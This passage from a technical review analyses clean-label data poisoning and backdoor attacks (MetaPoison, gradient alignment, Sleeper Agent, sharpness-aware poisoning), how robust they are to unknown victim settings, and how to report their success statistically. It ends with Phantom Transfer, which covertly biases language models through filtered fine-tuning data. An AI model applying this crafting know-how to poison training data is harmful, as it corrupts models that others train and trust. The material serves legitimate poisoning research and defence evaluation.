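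Simulating more steps on each surrogate helped much less. One step was too few, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better.

The surrogates' loss is also a poor guide to how well the poisons will work. In a test with 10% of the data poisoned, this loss stopped improving after about 25 crafting steps. But when Huang and colleagues trained 20 new victims on the poisons saved at each of several stages, the attack kept getting stronger for up to 200 steps. An attacker who wants to estimate the success rate therefore has to test the poisons on separately trained models.

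MetaPoison's 24 surrogates all had the same learning rate and batch size, so the attack averages over seeds and stages of training but not over these settings. It was still robust to changes in them. An attacker could also sample settings, and Geiping and colleagues did something similar against victims that clip gradients and add noise to them. They applied the same clipping to the poisons' gradient and drew new noise each time they computed the alignment. They call this a good baseline counter-attack, but it assumes that the attacker knows how much noise the victim adds.

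### Restarts, ensembles and retraining

Gradient alignment works with a single surrogate, so Geiping and colleagues could use computation for restarts instead of more surrogates, crafting poisons from several random starting points and keeping the best set. This guards against a poor optimization but adds no information about other victims. Restarts alone still improved success, and larger ensembles benefited from more restarts.

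The 2021 benchmark, with perturbations of up to 8 per pixel, shows what additional surrogates contribute.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNetV2 victims | VGG11 victims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Using four copies of ResNet-18 as surrogates raised success against new ResNet-18 victims by ten points but barely changed success against the other two architectures. Success against VGG11 rose only when the ensemble contained VGG11 networks. Averaging over surrogates seems to protect the attack mainly against the kinds of variation the surrogates include. With 100 trials per setting, the ten-point gain is uncertain, but the 27-point gain on VGG11 is too large to be chance.

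These surrogates had learned from clean data, whereas a victim learns from the poisons throughout its training. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reduced this mismatch by retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data during crafting. It is a backdoor attack that uses gradient alignment. The poisons carry only faint perturbations, and the trigger, a small coloured patch, appears only on the images the attacker later wants misclassified. The attacker retrains the surrogate at four evenly spaced points during the 250 crafting steps.

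Souri and colleagues tested retraining with different numbers of surrogates on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 for both surrogates and victims and poisoned 1% of the data.

| Surrogates | Success without retraining | Success with four retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining a single surrogate raised success by 22 percentage points, and using four surrogates without retraining raised it by 11. Their benefits overlap, since adding three more surrogates to a retrained one gained only 3 points. Success was 70.7% with two retrainings and 86.5% with eight, and four gave nearly all of the benefit. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, two retrainings raised success from 22% to 44%.

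Each training run of a surrogate lasted 40 epochs, so one surrogate with four retrainings took 200 epochs and four surrogates without retraining took 160. With a similar amount of training, retraining gave a success rate about 10 points higher, with a standard error of about 7 points.

Retraining gives the attacker five successive sets of weights to craft on, and part of the gain may come from their variety. The four-surrogate ensemble partly controls for this, since it also provides several sets of weights, none of them trained on poisons. A better control would retrain the surrogate equally often on clean data.

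Retraining did not make the poisons work well on other architectures. Poisons made with one retrained ResNet-18 succeeded on only 29% of triggered images with MobileNetV2 victims and 32% with VGG11 victims. Poisons made without retraining, using ensembles of two architectures other than the victim's, succeeded on 42% and 55%, respectively.

An attack with a high average success rate can also fail in many runs. In a repeat of the main experiment with random patches, the mean success rate was 82% over 24 runs, with a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. Souri and colleagues report that success ranged from almost all triggered images to very few. Each run had its own pair of classes, patch, poisons and victim, so the spread is not due to the victim's seed alone.

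### What the hedges cost

Geiping and colleagues estimated the cost of MetaPoison in epochs of ordinary training. Each of the 60 crafting steps involves 24 surrogates, and each surrogate needs two simulated epochs and one clean epoch. They double the total to allow for differentiating through the simulation, then add the cost of training the surrogates to their staggered starting points:

$$3\times2\times60\times24+\sum_{k=0}^{23}k=8{,}640+276=8{,}916$$

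The published figure is 8,893 because the paper gives the sum as 253. Either total equals more than 220 full training runs of 40 epochs, the length the paper used for its victim.

Huang and colleagues make their attack sound less computationally demanding. They count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, compared with 12,000 for feature collision, and report about six GPU-hours to craft 500 poisons. The estimates are compatible if an epoch takes about 2.4 seconds, which is plausible for their six-layer network. An epoch takes more compute with a larger network or dataset, which is why Geiping and colleagues used no ensembles on ImageNet.

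A cheaper calculation can also free computing time for more surrogates. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, avoid second derivatives by comparing the training loss at two nearby points. With $a=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ and $g=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)$, a small move of size $\alpha$ in the direction the attacker wants changes the training loss by

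$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta-\alpha a)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)\approx-\alpha\langle a,g\rangle$$

The attacker changes the poisons to make this difference more negative, which increases the inner product of the two gradients. The method is therefore close to gradient alignment, but it doesn't divide by the gradients' lengths. It took half as long as MetaPoison on large networks such as VGG and ResNet. Zheng and Li report 97.8% success when the attacker knows the architecture and over 80% overall when the attacker does not.

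### Crafting against the worst nearby model

A worst-case attacker looks for the possible victim on which the poisons work least well and improves them there. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, define the possible victims as all models that fit the poisoned data well:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;D_\Delta)\le\tau$$

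An attacker can't literally achieve this goal against most deep networks. A large network can usually fit the whole poisoned training set and still give the target its true label, so the maximum stays high whatever the poisons are. The set of models includes many that ordinary training would never produce.

He and colleagues therefore search only within a distance $\rho$ of one trained model $\theta^*$:

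$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v)$$

The attacker's loss rises fastest along its own gradient $a$, so for a small radius the worst perturbation and the resulting loss are approximately

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{a}{\|a\|},\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\rho\,\|a\|$$

This loss is small only at weights where the attacker's loss is low and flat, so that small changes to the model do little to undo the attack. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for flat regions of the ordinary training loss.

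The version for targeted poisoning is simpler than this objective suggests. He and colleagues start with a surrogate trained on clean data, compute the attacker's gradient once at the perturbed weights, and hold it fixed while they align the poisons with it. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss, the new gradient is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\approx a+\frac{\rho}{\|a\|}\,Ha$$

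The attack changes the direction the poisons match, based on the curvature of the attacker's loss near a clean model. It never searches for the worst model trained on the current poisons. The backdoor version comes closer to doing this, because it builds on Souri and colleagues' attack and repeats the search after each retraining on poisoned data.

### Results under changed training algorithms

He and colleagues crafted poisons on ResNet-18, then trained ResNet-18 victims on the poisoned data in five ways. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by at most 16.

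| Victim's training | Gradient alignment | With worst-case step | *Sleeper Agent* backdoor | With worst-case step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Cutout | 82.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 74.3% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

The worst-case step raised success in every row, by 5 to 8 points for targeted poisoning. Standard errors are about 3.5 points in a near-identical experiment with SGD, so the gain in any single row is weak evidence. The attack also beat gradient alignment at both smaller perturbation limits and on CIFAR-100, where it raised success from gradient alignment's 62% to 87% with perturbations of up to 8.

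A stronger attack is not necessarily less sensitive to the recipe, though. When victims switched from SGD to mixup, gradient alignment lost 14.7 points and the new attack lost 14.6. In the normal model of the margin, those losses correspond to shifts of 0.40 and 0.45 standard deviations. The worst-case step raised both the average and the lowest result across the five recipes by about 7 points, as one would expect from an attack that is stronger everywhere.

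The results for availability poisoning are mixed. With error-minimizing noise, a victim's test accuracy rose from 21.2% under SGD to 28.9% under sharpness-aware minimization. Adding the worst-case step made the poisons less sensitive to this change, with accuracy rising only from 10.9% to 11.3%. Under mixup, accuracy reached 40.8% without the step and 36.7% with it, so the poisons made with the step lost more of their effect.

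He and colleagues also trained victims for 500 epochs, and with a cyclical learning rate. The backdoor and availability attacks with the worst-case step still outperformed the original attacks under both schedules. Training length may also explain why gradient alignment reached only 73% here, compared with about 90% in the paper that introduced it, because the victims here trained for 160 epochs instead of 40, and He and colleagues found lower success after the longer training.

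Two results in the table do not match earlier ones. Cutout made the attacks stronger, whereas it weakened gradient alignment in Borgnia and colleagues' tests. Victims trained with Adam were slightly easier to poison than those trained with SGD, which agrees with the conclusion of the 2021 reruns but not with their feature collision result. These disagreements make it hard for an attacker to know which training recipe is the worst case.

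Researchers have since taken up the method. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea to recommender systems and repeats the search for a worst-case model as the poisons change. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) uses He and colleagues' backdoor to test whether sharpness measurements can tell a poisoned network from a clean one. The paper describes the attack as more robust to uncertainty about retraining but does not test this claim. Researchers also still use older attacks. Han and colleagues chose feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as representative attacks for their October 2026 study.

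### Nearby weights and other seeds

The worst-case attack relies on models near the surrogate to stand in for victims that start from other random weights, but its search radius is far smaller than the distance between two random starts. He et al. use a radius of 0.05, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the perturbation changes a typical weight by about 0.000015. A common initialization method draws the weights of the network's widest layers with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so two seeds start more than a thousand times further apart than the search reaches. At a learning rate of 0.1, even one step along a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by twice the radius.

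However, the distance between two networks' weights is an imperfect measure of how differently they behave. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move the weights a long way without changing the function the network computes, so two victims with very different weights can treat the target alike. A small perturbation to the weights might also reveal a weakness that many victims share, such as a target that only just falls into the attacker's class.

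Tests with ensembles give some indirect evidence about whether nearby weights represent other seeds well. If they do, adding surrogates with other seeds should help little. He et al. combined the two methods and recorded the running time.

| Surrogates | Targeted success | Time | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 157 s | 97.1% | 4,031 s |
| 2 | 83.5% | 319 s | 98.2% | 8,130 s |
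| 4 | 86.3% | 748 s | 98.9% | 16,254 s |
| 8 | 87.1% | 1,563 s | 100% | 30,889 s |

Using eight surrogates raised targeted success by 7 points, about as much as the worst-case step had added to ordinary gradient alignment. Other networks apparently contribute something that nearby weights do not, though the uncertainty is again several points. The extra surrogates made crafting ten times slower, while the worst-case step requires little extra computation. The worst-case attack did better than small ensembles without the step and about as well as large ones, in much less time.

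Targeted success was 76.5% at a perturbation radius of 0.01, peaked at 82.1% at 0.1, and fell to 69.3% at 0.5, below the result without any perturbation. The wider search did not include more realistic victims, possibly because the perturbed network no longer fit the training data at that distance or because the linear approximation had become inaccurate.

He et al. acknowledge that their search is local and stays within one architecture. A more direct test would be to craft many sets of poisons and measure how easily small changes to one trained victim's weights undo each attack. If this measure predicted how often victims trained with new seeds resisted the attack, nearby weights would be a useful substitute for other seeds, even if different seeds produced networks with very different weights.

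### Tests against hidden settings

In 2020, two groups tested their poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on uploaded data without revealing its architecture or training recipe. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had perturbed using a 20-layer network. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and the poisoning had little effect on validation accuracy.

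A success rate above 15% across 20 models means at least four successes. Four successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and the range should be even wider because each target appears twice.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a slightly reduced version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned, and trained the service's model on it five times. They allowed perturbations of up to 32 per pixel, twice the largest limit in their other ImageNet tests. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction for the target in one run and among its top five in all five runs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this is very unlikely to be chance, and the poisons clearly influenced every model, but usually not enough for the attack to succeed.

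This test used a single target, so one success in five is weak evidence of how other targets would fare. Neither test can show which hidden choice weakened the attack, because the architecture, recipe and seed could all differ from the surrogate's. But the tests do show that poisons can still have some effect when the attacker knows none of these.

### Larger budgets, simple triggers and easier targets

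An attacker can also hedge by making the attack stronger overall. As the section on random seeds explained, a change of recipe weakens an attack less if it succeeds by a comfortable margin than if it barely succeeds. Adding poisons can provide that margin without knowledge of the victim's settings. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor succeeded on 25% of triggered images with 50 poisons, 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500.

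He and colleagues' results allow a rough exchange rate between budget and optimization. The table gives targeted success on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation limit | Gradient alignment, 0.2% poisoned | With worst-case step, 0.2% poisoned | Gradient alignment, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 10.3% |

On this dataset, the worst-case step helped nearly as much as using five times as many poisons. On CIFAR-100, the extra poisons helped more than the worst-case step at the two higher perturbation limits. Raising the perturbation limit helped far more than either, but it also makes the changes easier to see.

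Poisoning more of the data does not always help. Geiping and colleagues measured 90% success against a single target with 1% of the data poisoned, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%. With four targets at once, the average success per target rose from 36% with 1% poisoned to 65% with 4%, then fell to 46% with 6%. They do not explain the fall, but a fixed number of crafting steps may be too few for so many poisons.

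A larger set of poisons also protects against losing some of them. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the ImageNet training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack still succeeded in all five runs, and when they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs with half the data removed and three of five with 70% removed. Five runs is a very small sample, but the attack evidently did not need every poison or the exact training set.

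The budget depends on how much of the data an attacker can control. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of large web datasets such as LAION-400M by buying expired domain names that the datasets still listed. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

Simple backdoors with a visible patch need no surrogate, and the success of the one Tajalli and colleagues included in their comparison hardly varied across seeds. But someone who inspects the data may notice the patch and the wrong labels, and the attacker must later be able to add the patch to the model's inputs.

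Attackers need optimization in large part because they are trying to avoid detection. Souri and colleagues limited two older backdoors to faint perturbations with correct labels and tested them on victims trained from scratch. Each succeeded about 4% of the time, averaged over three architectures, compared with 80% for their own attack. A larger poisoning budget can also make up for other handicaps. When they could not restrict the poisons to images from the attacker's chosen class, success fell to 42%, but tripling the budget from 1% to 3% raised it to 67%.

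An attacker who has a choice of targets can hedge by choosing one that is easy to misclassify. Xu and colleagues propose a measure of this that requires only a clean model with weights $\theta$. They take one step along the gradient for the attacker's label and find the smallest step that changes the prediction:

$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})\ \text{gives}\ x^t\ \text{the label}\ y^{\text{adv}}\big\}$$

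A short distance suggests that a small change to the model could make it misclassify the target. Xu and colleagues compute this distance on eight clean models with different initial weights. They intend it to help defenders find vulnerable inputs and protect them first.

They assume in their experiments that the attacker knows the architecture and training scheme, because they wanted to assess the strongest threat and regard attacks through surrogate models as much weaker. The measure would be more useful for hedging if the same targets stayed easy to attack under different training recipes. Testing that would require attacking each target under several recipes, with enough seeds to separate the effect of the recipe from chance.

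## How to measure and report variation across victim runs

Many of the comparisons so far are hard to settle because published success rates average over several kinds of repetition. A rate based on 80 victims can be fairly precise or nearly useless, depending on how many different targets those victims faced.

### Four levels of repetition

A full poisoning experiment has four levels. The researcher picks training recipes, draws poisoning cases, crafts one or more sets of poisons for each case, and trains one or more victims on each set.

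| Level | What changes | What repeating it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The victim's settings | Whether the attack carries over to other settings |
| Case | Target, attacker's label and base images | How far success depends on the choice of target |
| Crafted set | Random draws during crafting | Whether the attacker could gain by crafting again |
| Victim run | Random draws during training | How likely the same poisons are to work on the next victim |

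Runs are nested within crafted sets, and crafted sets within cases. A researcher can draw all three at random, so their averages describe a larger population. But a list of five recipes is rarely a random sample of what victims use, so averaging over the list means little, and it is better to report each recipe separately. It also helps to train victims under every recipe on the same poisons, as Huang and colleagues did.

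For one recipe, suppose there are $n$ cases, $q$ crafted sets per case and $m$ victims per set. The variance of the average success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{craft}}}{nq}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nqm}$$

Training more victims shrinks only the last term. A thousand victims trained on poisons for one target would give a precise success rate for those poisons but almost no information about other targets.

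### What the published designs estimate

The main studies of targeted poisoning repeated different levels.

| Experiment | Cases | Sets per case | Victims per set | Victims in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, main tests | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Huang and colleagues, changed settings | 10 | 1 | 30 | 300 |
| Huang and colleagues, repeated crafting | 1 | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
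| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Huang and colleagues used the first ten test images of the target class and kept the pair of classes fixed, so their main averages describe attacks on a particular pair, such as poisoned dogs used against birds, and not attacks in general. Geiping and colleagues drew the classes, the target and the base images at random for each case. They tuned their attack on one set of random seeds and evaluated it on another. They advised later researchers to draw new cases, and preferably more of them, to avoid overfitting to the original ten cases.

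Schwarzschild and colleagues used more cases, 100 in all, and trained a single victim for each on a given architecture. Using the same cases for every attack makes comparisons fairer, but a later attack tuned on those cases could look better than it is, so its designers should tune on other cases.

With one victim per case, the outcomes are independent draws, and the benchmark's formula for the standard error is correct:

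$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $N$ is the number of trials. The formula covers differences between targets and between runs together, but doesn't separate the two.

The formula no longer holds when several victims share a set of poisons. In the benchmark's transfer learning test, each set of poisons faced two unfamiliar victims, and the printed errors match $N=200$, as if all the runs were independent. For example, a success rate of 3.5% has an error of 1.30 points, where 100 trials would give 1.84. By contrast, the errors for averages over three architectures trained from scratch are larger than independent runs would give. Gradient matching's 26% success rate has an error of 4.38 points, which matches $N=100$ although the average covers 300 runs. That error is right only if each set of poisons either succeeds against all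 three victims or fails against all three.

### Why 80 runs can be worth 15

Two victims trained on the same poisons tend to have the same outcome because they face the same target. If case $i$ has success probability $p_i$, two of its runs are independent once $p_i$ is known. Across randomly drawn cases, however, their outcomes $Y_{i1}$ and $Y_{i2}$ have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_{i1},Y_{i2})=\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^2=\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

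Dividing by the variance of a single outcome gives the within-case correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance that lies between cases. With $n$ cases, one crafted set per case and $m$ victims per set, the variance of the average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when all targets are equally hard and $m$ when every case either always succeeds or always fails.

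Geiping and colleagues' results show how large it can be. When only the victim used augmentation, gradient alignment succeeded in 32.5% of 80 runs, with a published standard error of 12.27 points. According to their appendix, they first average the eight victims of each case and then compute the standard error from the ten case averages, so the correlation is already in the published error. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have given

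$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325\times0.675}{80}}=0.052$$

or 5.2 points. The design effect is therefore $(12.27/5.24)^2\approx5.5$, and the correlation is $(5.5-1)/7\approx0.64$. For estimating the average, these 80 runs carry about as much information as 15 runs on 15 different targets.

Other results from the same study give very different values.

| Attack and victim | Success | Published error | Error if runs were independent | Design effect | Correlation |
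|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment, only the victim augments, 18 layers | 32.5% | 12.27 | 5.24 | 5.5 | 0.64 |
| Gradient alignment, 18 layers | 90.0% | 3.87 | 3.35 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Gradient alignment, 6 layers | 86.25% | 9.43 | 3.85 | 6.0 | 0.71 |
| Feature collision, 6 layers | 52.5% | 12.85 | 5.58 | 5.3 | 0.61 |
| MetaPoison, 18 layers | 42.5% | 8.33 | 5.53 | 2.3 | 0.18 |

Ten cases are too few to estimate any of these correlations well. One case in the augmentation experiment appears to repeat the second row, with the same attack and settings. Its result was 91.25% with an error of 6.14 points, which implies a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.05.

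The published errors are also slightly too small. Feature collision on the 18-layer network succeeded once in 80 runs, and its printed error of 1.19 points comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of cases, 10. The usual estimate divides by 9 and gives 1.25. If the 32.5% result has the same problem, its design effect rises to 6.1 and its correlation to about 0.73. With only ten cases, a 95% interval also needs a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the corrected interval for the 32.5% result runs from about 3% to 62%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 22% to 43%.

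Sometimes readers can work out from the printed error how the successes were spread across targets. Bullseye polytope succeeded in three of 80 runs, and its printed error of 3.56 points is possible only if all three were on the same target.

### Intervals for very high and very low rates

The usual formula fails when every run has the same outcome. Geiping and colleagues report 100% success with an error of 0.00 in one setting, but nobody can infer from a limited number of runs that an attack never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every success probability $p$ for which the observed rate would not be surprising:

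$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},\qquad z=1.96\text{ for }95\%$$

If all $N$ runs succeed, then $\hat p=1$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $1-p$ leaves $1-p\le z^2p/N$, so the lower limit is

$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{N}{N+z^2}$$

Ten successes in ten runs give a lower bound of $10/13.84$, or about 72%, on the success rate. (The section on training length used a one-sided bound, which would give 74% here.) So an attack that fails in a quarter of runs could still succeed in all ten test runs.

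When each case has several victims, $N$ should be the effective number of runs, which is the total number divided by the design effect. For the 100% result, the effective number is between 10 and 80, which puts the lower confidence limit between 72% and 95%. The data can't narrow these ranges, because the correlation between runs of the same case can't be estimated when every run succeeds.

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained one victim per case and reported 80% success with 0.05% of the images poisoned. If they used their usual ten cases, eight attacks succeeded, and the 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94%.

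Schwarzschild and colleagues handled rare successes by setting $\hat p$ to one half in the error formula whenever there were fewer than five successes or five failures. This safe but crude rule turns a single success in 100 trials into 1% with an error of 5 points, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The narrower interval helps to show whether a weak attack succeeds more often than a clean model makes ordinary mistakes.

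### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose crafting one set of poisons costs $c_P$ and training one victim costs $c_V$. With one set per case, the total cost is $n(c_P+mc_V)$. Multiplying this by the variance of the average removes $n$ and leaves, apart from a constant,

$$(c_P+mc_V)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

The best number of victims per case is the $m$ that makes this product smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

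$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_V}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

When crafting takes a lot of compute, it is therefore better to train more victims per case, because reusing each set of poisons saves crafting new ones. More cases are better when results differ widely between targets. If crafting takes as much compute as one victim run and $\rho$ is 0.64, the formula gives 0.75 victims per case, so each case should get one victim.

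MetaPoison's poisons take much more compute to craft. Huang and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons. At the 2.4 seconds per epoch estimated earlier, a 200-epoch victim takes about eight minutes to train, so crafting takes as much GPU time as training 45 victims. The best number of victims per case is then about 5 if the correlation is 0.64 and about 14 if it is 0.18. Huang and colleagues trained six victims per target, which was a reasonable choice.

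The next table shows different ways to divide 80 victim runs for an attack with a true success rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.64.

| Cases | Victims per case | Standard error | Sets of poisons to craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 12.3 points | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 8.9 points | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 6.7 points | 40 |
| 80 | 1 | 5.2 points | 80 |

The last row gives the most precise average, but it provides no information about the victim's seed. Two victims per case are enough to fix this. If the two have different outcomes in a share $d$ of the cases, the run variance is estimated by

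$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}}=\frac{d}{2}$$

because two independent runs of case $i$ disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. For example, if an attack succeeds half the time overall and the two victims disagree in 16 of 40 cases, the run variance is 0.20. The total is 0.25, so the seed accounts for about four fifths of it.

These formulas optimize the estimate of average success over targets. Measuring how reliably an attack works on one image requires many victims for that image, but no other cases. With eight runs, the standard error of a single case's estimated success probability can be as high as 18 percentage points.

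Crafting extra poison sets rarely seems worth the effort. In Huang and colleagues' test on one bird, six sets gave nearly the same distribution of margins. A researcher can check whether this holds for a new attack by crafting two sets for only a few cases.

### Two figures for the same attack

The two published results for gradient matching on MobileNetV2 are a good test of these methods. Geiping and colleagues measured 36% on the benchmark and Schwarzschild and colleagues 25%, each with 100 trials. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

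$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.64+0.25\times0.75}{100}}=0.065$$

The 11-point gap is 1.7 times this error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the usual test does not rule out noise.

However, the samples are probably not independent, because the benchmark fixes the cases. A paired test uses only the cases on which the two groups had different outcomes. Let $b$ be the number of cases in which only Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded and $c$ the number in which only the other group's did. The test statistic is

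$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The difference $b-c$ must be 11, but $b+c$, the number of cases on which the groups disagreed, could be anything from 11 to 61. As $b+c$ rises across that range, $z$ falls from 3.3, where chance is a very unlikely explanation, to 1.4, where chance is quite plausible. The gap is significant at the 5% level if the groups disagreed on at most 31 cases, which would be expected if the correlation between their outcomes on the same case were above about 0.28. With the correlation of 0.64 found in Geiping and colleagues' augmentation experiment, they would disagree on about 16 cases and $z$ would be 2.7.

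A paired test might therefore show a real difference where the unpaired one doesn't. Readers can't run it from the papers because neither reports the outcome of each case, which would have taken only a list of 100 zeros and ones.

The two papers may share some of their results, since both report exactly 45% on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11. Two separate sets of runs would match on both architectures only about once in a hundred attempts, even with the same cases. If the papers do share results, the MobileNetV2 gap could come from a change to one victim's training, or from a correction, and would be weak evidence of how reproducible the attack is.

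### Targets that the average hides

Even a precise average can mislead someone who cares about a particular target. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, argue that success rates over randomly chosen targets hide how much the targets vary in difficulty. Besides the 900 attacks on airplanes described earlier, they attacked 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class. Half were those that clean networks had classified correctly most consistently during training, and half were those classified correctly least consistently. With nine wrong labels per image and eight victims per label, this came to 72,000 runs.

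Gradient matching succeeded in 22% of runs on one image of a car, which clean networks classified correctly 99.9% of the time, averaged over all networks and epochs. It succeeded in 90% of runs on a second car, for which the same average was 68%, and in 99% of runs on a third, for which it was 3%. The average success rate over the three images is 70%, which is far above the rate for the first car and well below the rates for the other two.

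The attacker's label also mattered. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest, and attacks on birds ranged from 60% to 84%. Even with the label fixed, the targets differed greatly. Airplanes with their hardest label were misclassified as intended in 57% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 42 points between images. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is just under 50 points, which would occur if the attack on each image either always succeeded or always failed. The implied within-case correlation is about 0.68, close to the value from Geiping and colleagues' ten cases. It is probably higher than in a random sample of airplanes, because Xu and colleagues chose images from both extremes.

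Testing only with a large poison budget can hide these differences. In a test on the class "dog" with 1% of the data poisoned, attacks had a success rate of 96% on consistently classified targets and 99% on inconsistently classified ones. With 0.25% poisoned, the rates were 59% and 95%.

A clean network's confidence at the end of training doesn't reliably show which targets are hard to poison. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images that clean networks labeled correctly with over 99.8% confidence. Poisoning succeeded in 47% of runs for the group that networks had classified correctly more consistently during training, and in 91% for the other group.

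The simplest way to show such differences is to report how many cases succeeded in none of their runs, in one, and so on up to all of them. Part of the spread in such a histogram is just noise from the small number of runs per case. This can be removed with

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(p_i)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)-\frac{1}{m-1}\,\overline{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}$$

where the bar denotes the average over cases. In the 900 airplane attacks, noise explains little of the pattern. If every combination had had the average success probability of 79%, all eight victims would have fallen in about 15% of combinations. They fell in 59%.

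### Spread between conditions and spread between seeds

Repeated runs take much more compute with language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poison a model's fine-tuning data so that it comes to favour a chosen person, country or religion. They tell a teacher model to like the chosen subject and to answer ordinary questions briefly, then delete every answer that visibly refers to the subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers still name the subject when asked for their favourites. Each success rate comes from 50 such questions.

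The main experiment by Draganov and colleagues covers four subjects, four student models and two teachers, for 32 combinations. A further 96 runs test six defences on the dataset. These counts match one training run per combination. The researchers say compute costs limited their significance testing to results pooled across runs, and they report the mean and variance over the 32 undefended and 96 defended runs.

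When each combination is run only once, the variance across the results is the sum of the variance between combinations and the variance between seeds, and the two can't be separated. For example, after random removal of 10% of the data, GPT-4.1 students named the chosen subject in 64% of answers for Catholicism, 80% for Ronald Reagan, 33% for Stalin and 50% for the United Kingdom. The standard deviation of 20 points could come entirely from differences between the subjects, or those differences could largely vanish or change sign in a second set of runs. At best, the total variance gives a loose upper limit on the average effect of the seed.

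The pooled results are enough to support the study's main claim. Students trained on clean data almost never named the chosen subjects, while most poisoned students often did. No plausible seed effect could produce that contrast across so many combinations. However, four students share each of the eight poisoned datasets, so the 32 runs are not independent tests.

Conclusions about a single defence are less certain. Filtering out examples with unusual word frequencies cut the success rate for Stalin on GPT-4.1 to 10%, compared with 33% after random removal. But the filter removed only about 4% of the poisoned examples, fewer than random removal did, and a stronger version left the success rate at 20%. The 10% result may be due more to the seed than to the defence, and a second run would be needed to tell.

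A few repeats would have helped a lot. If a researcher trains a second student for $K$ of the combinations, the seed variance is estimated by

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Y_{k1}-Y_{k2})^2$$

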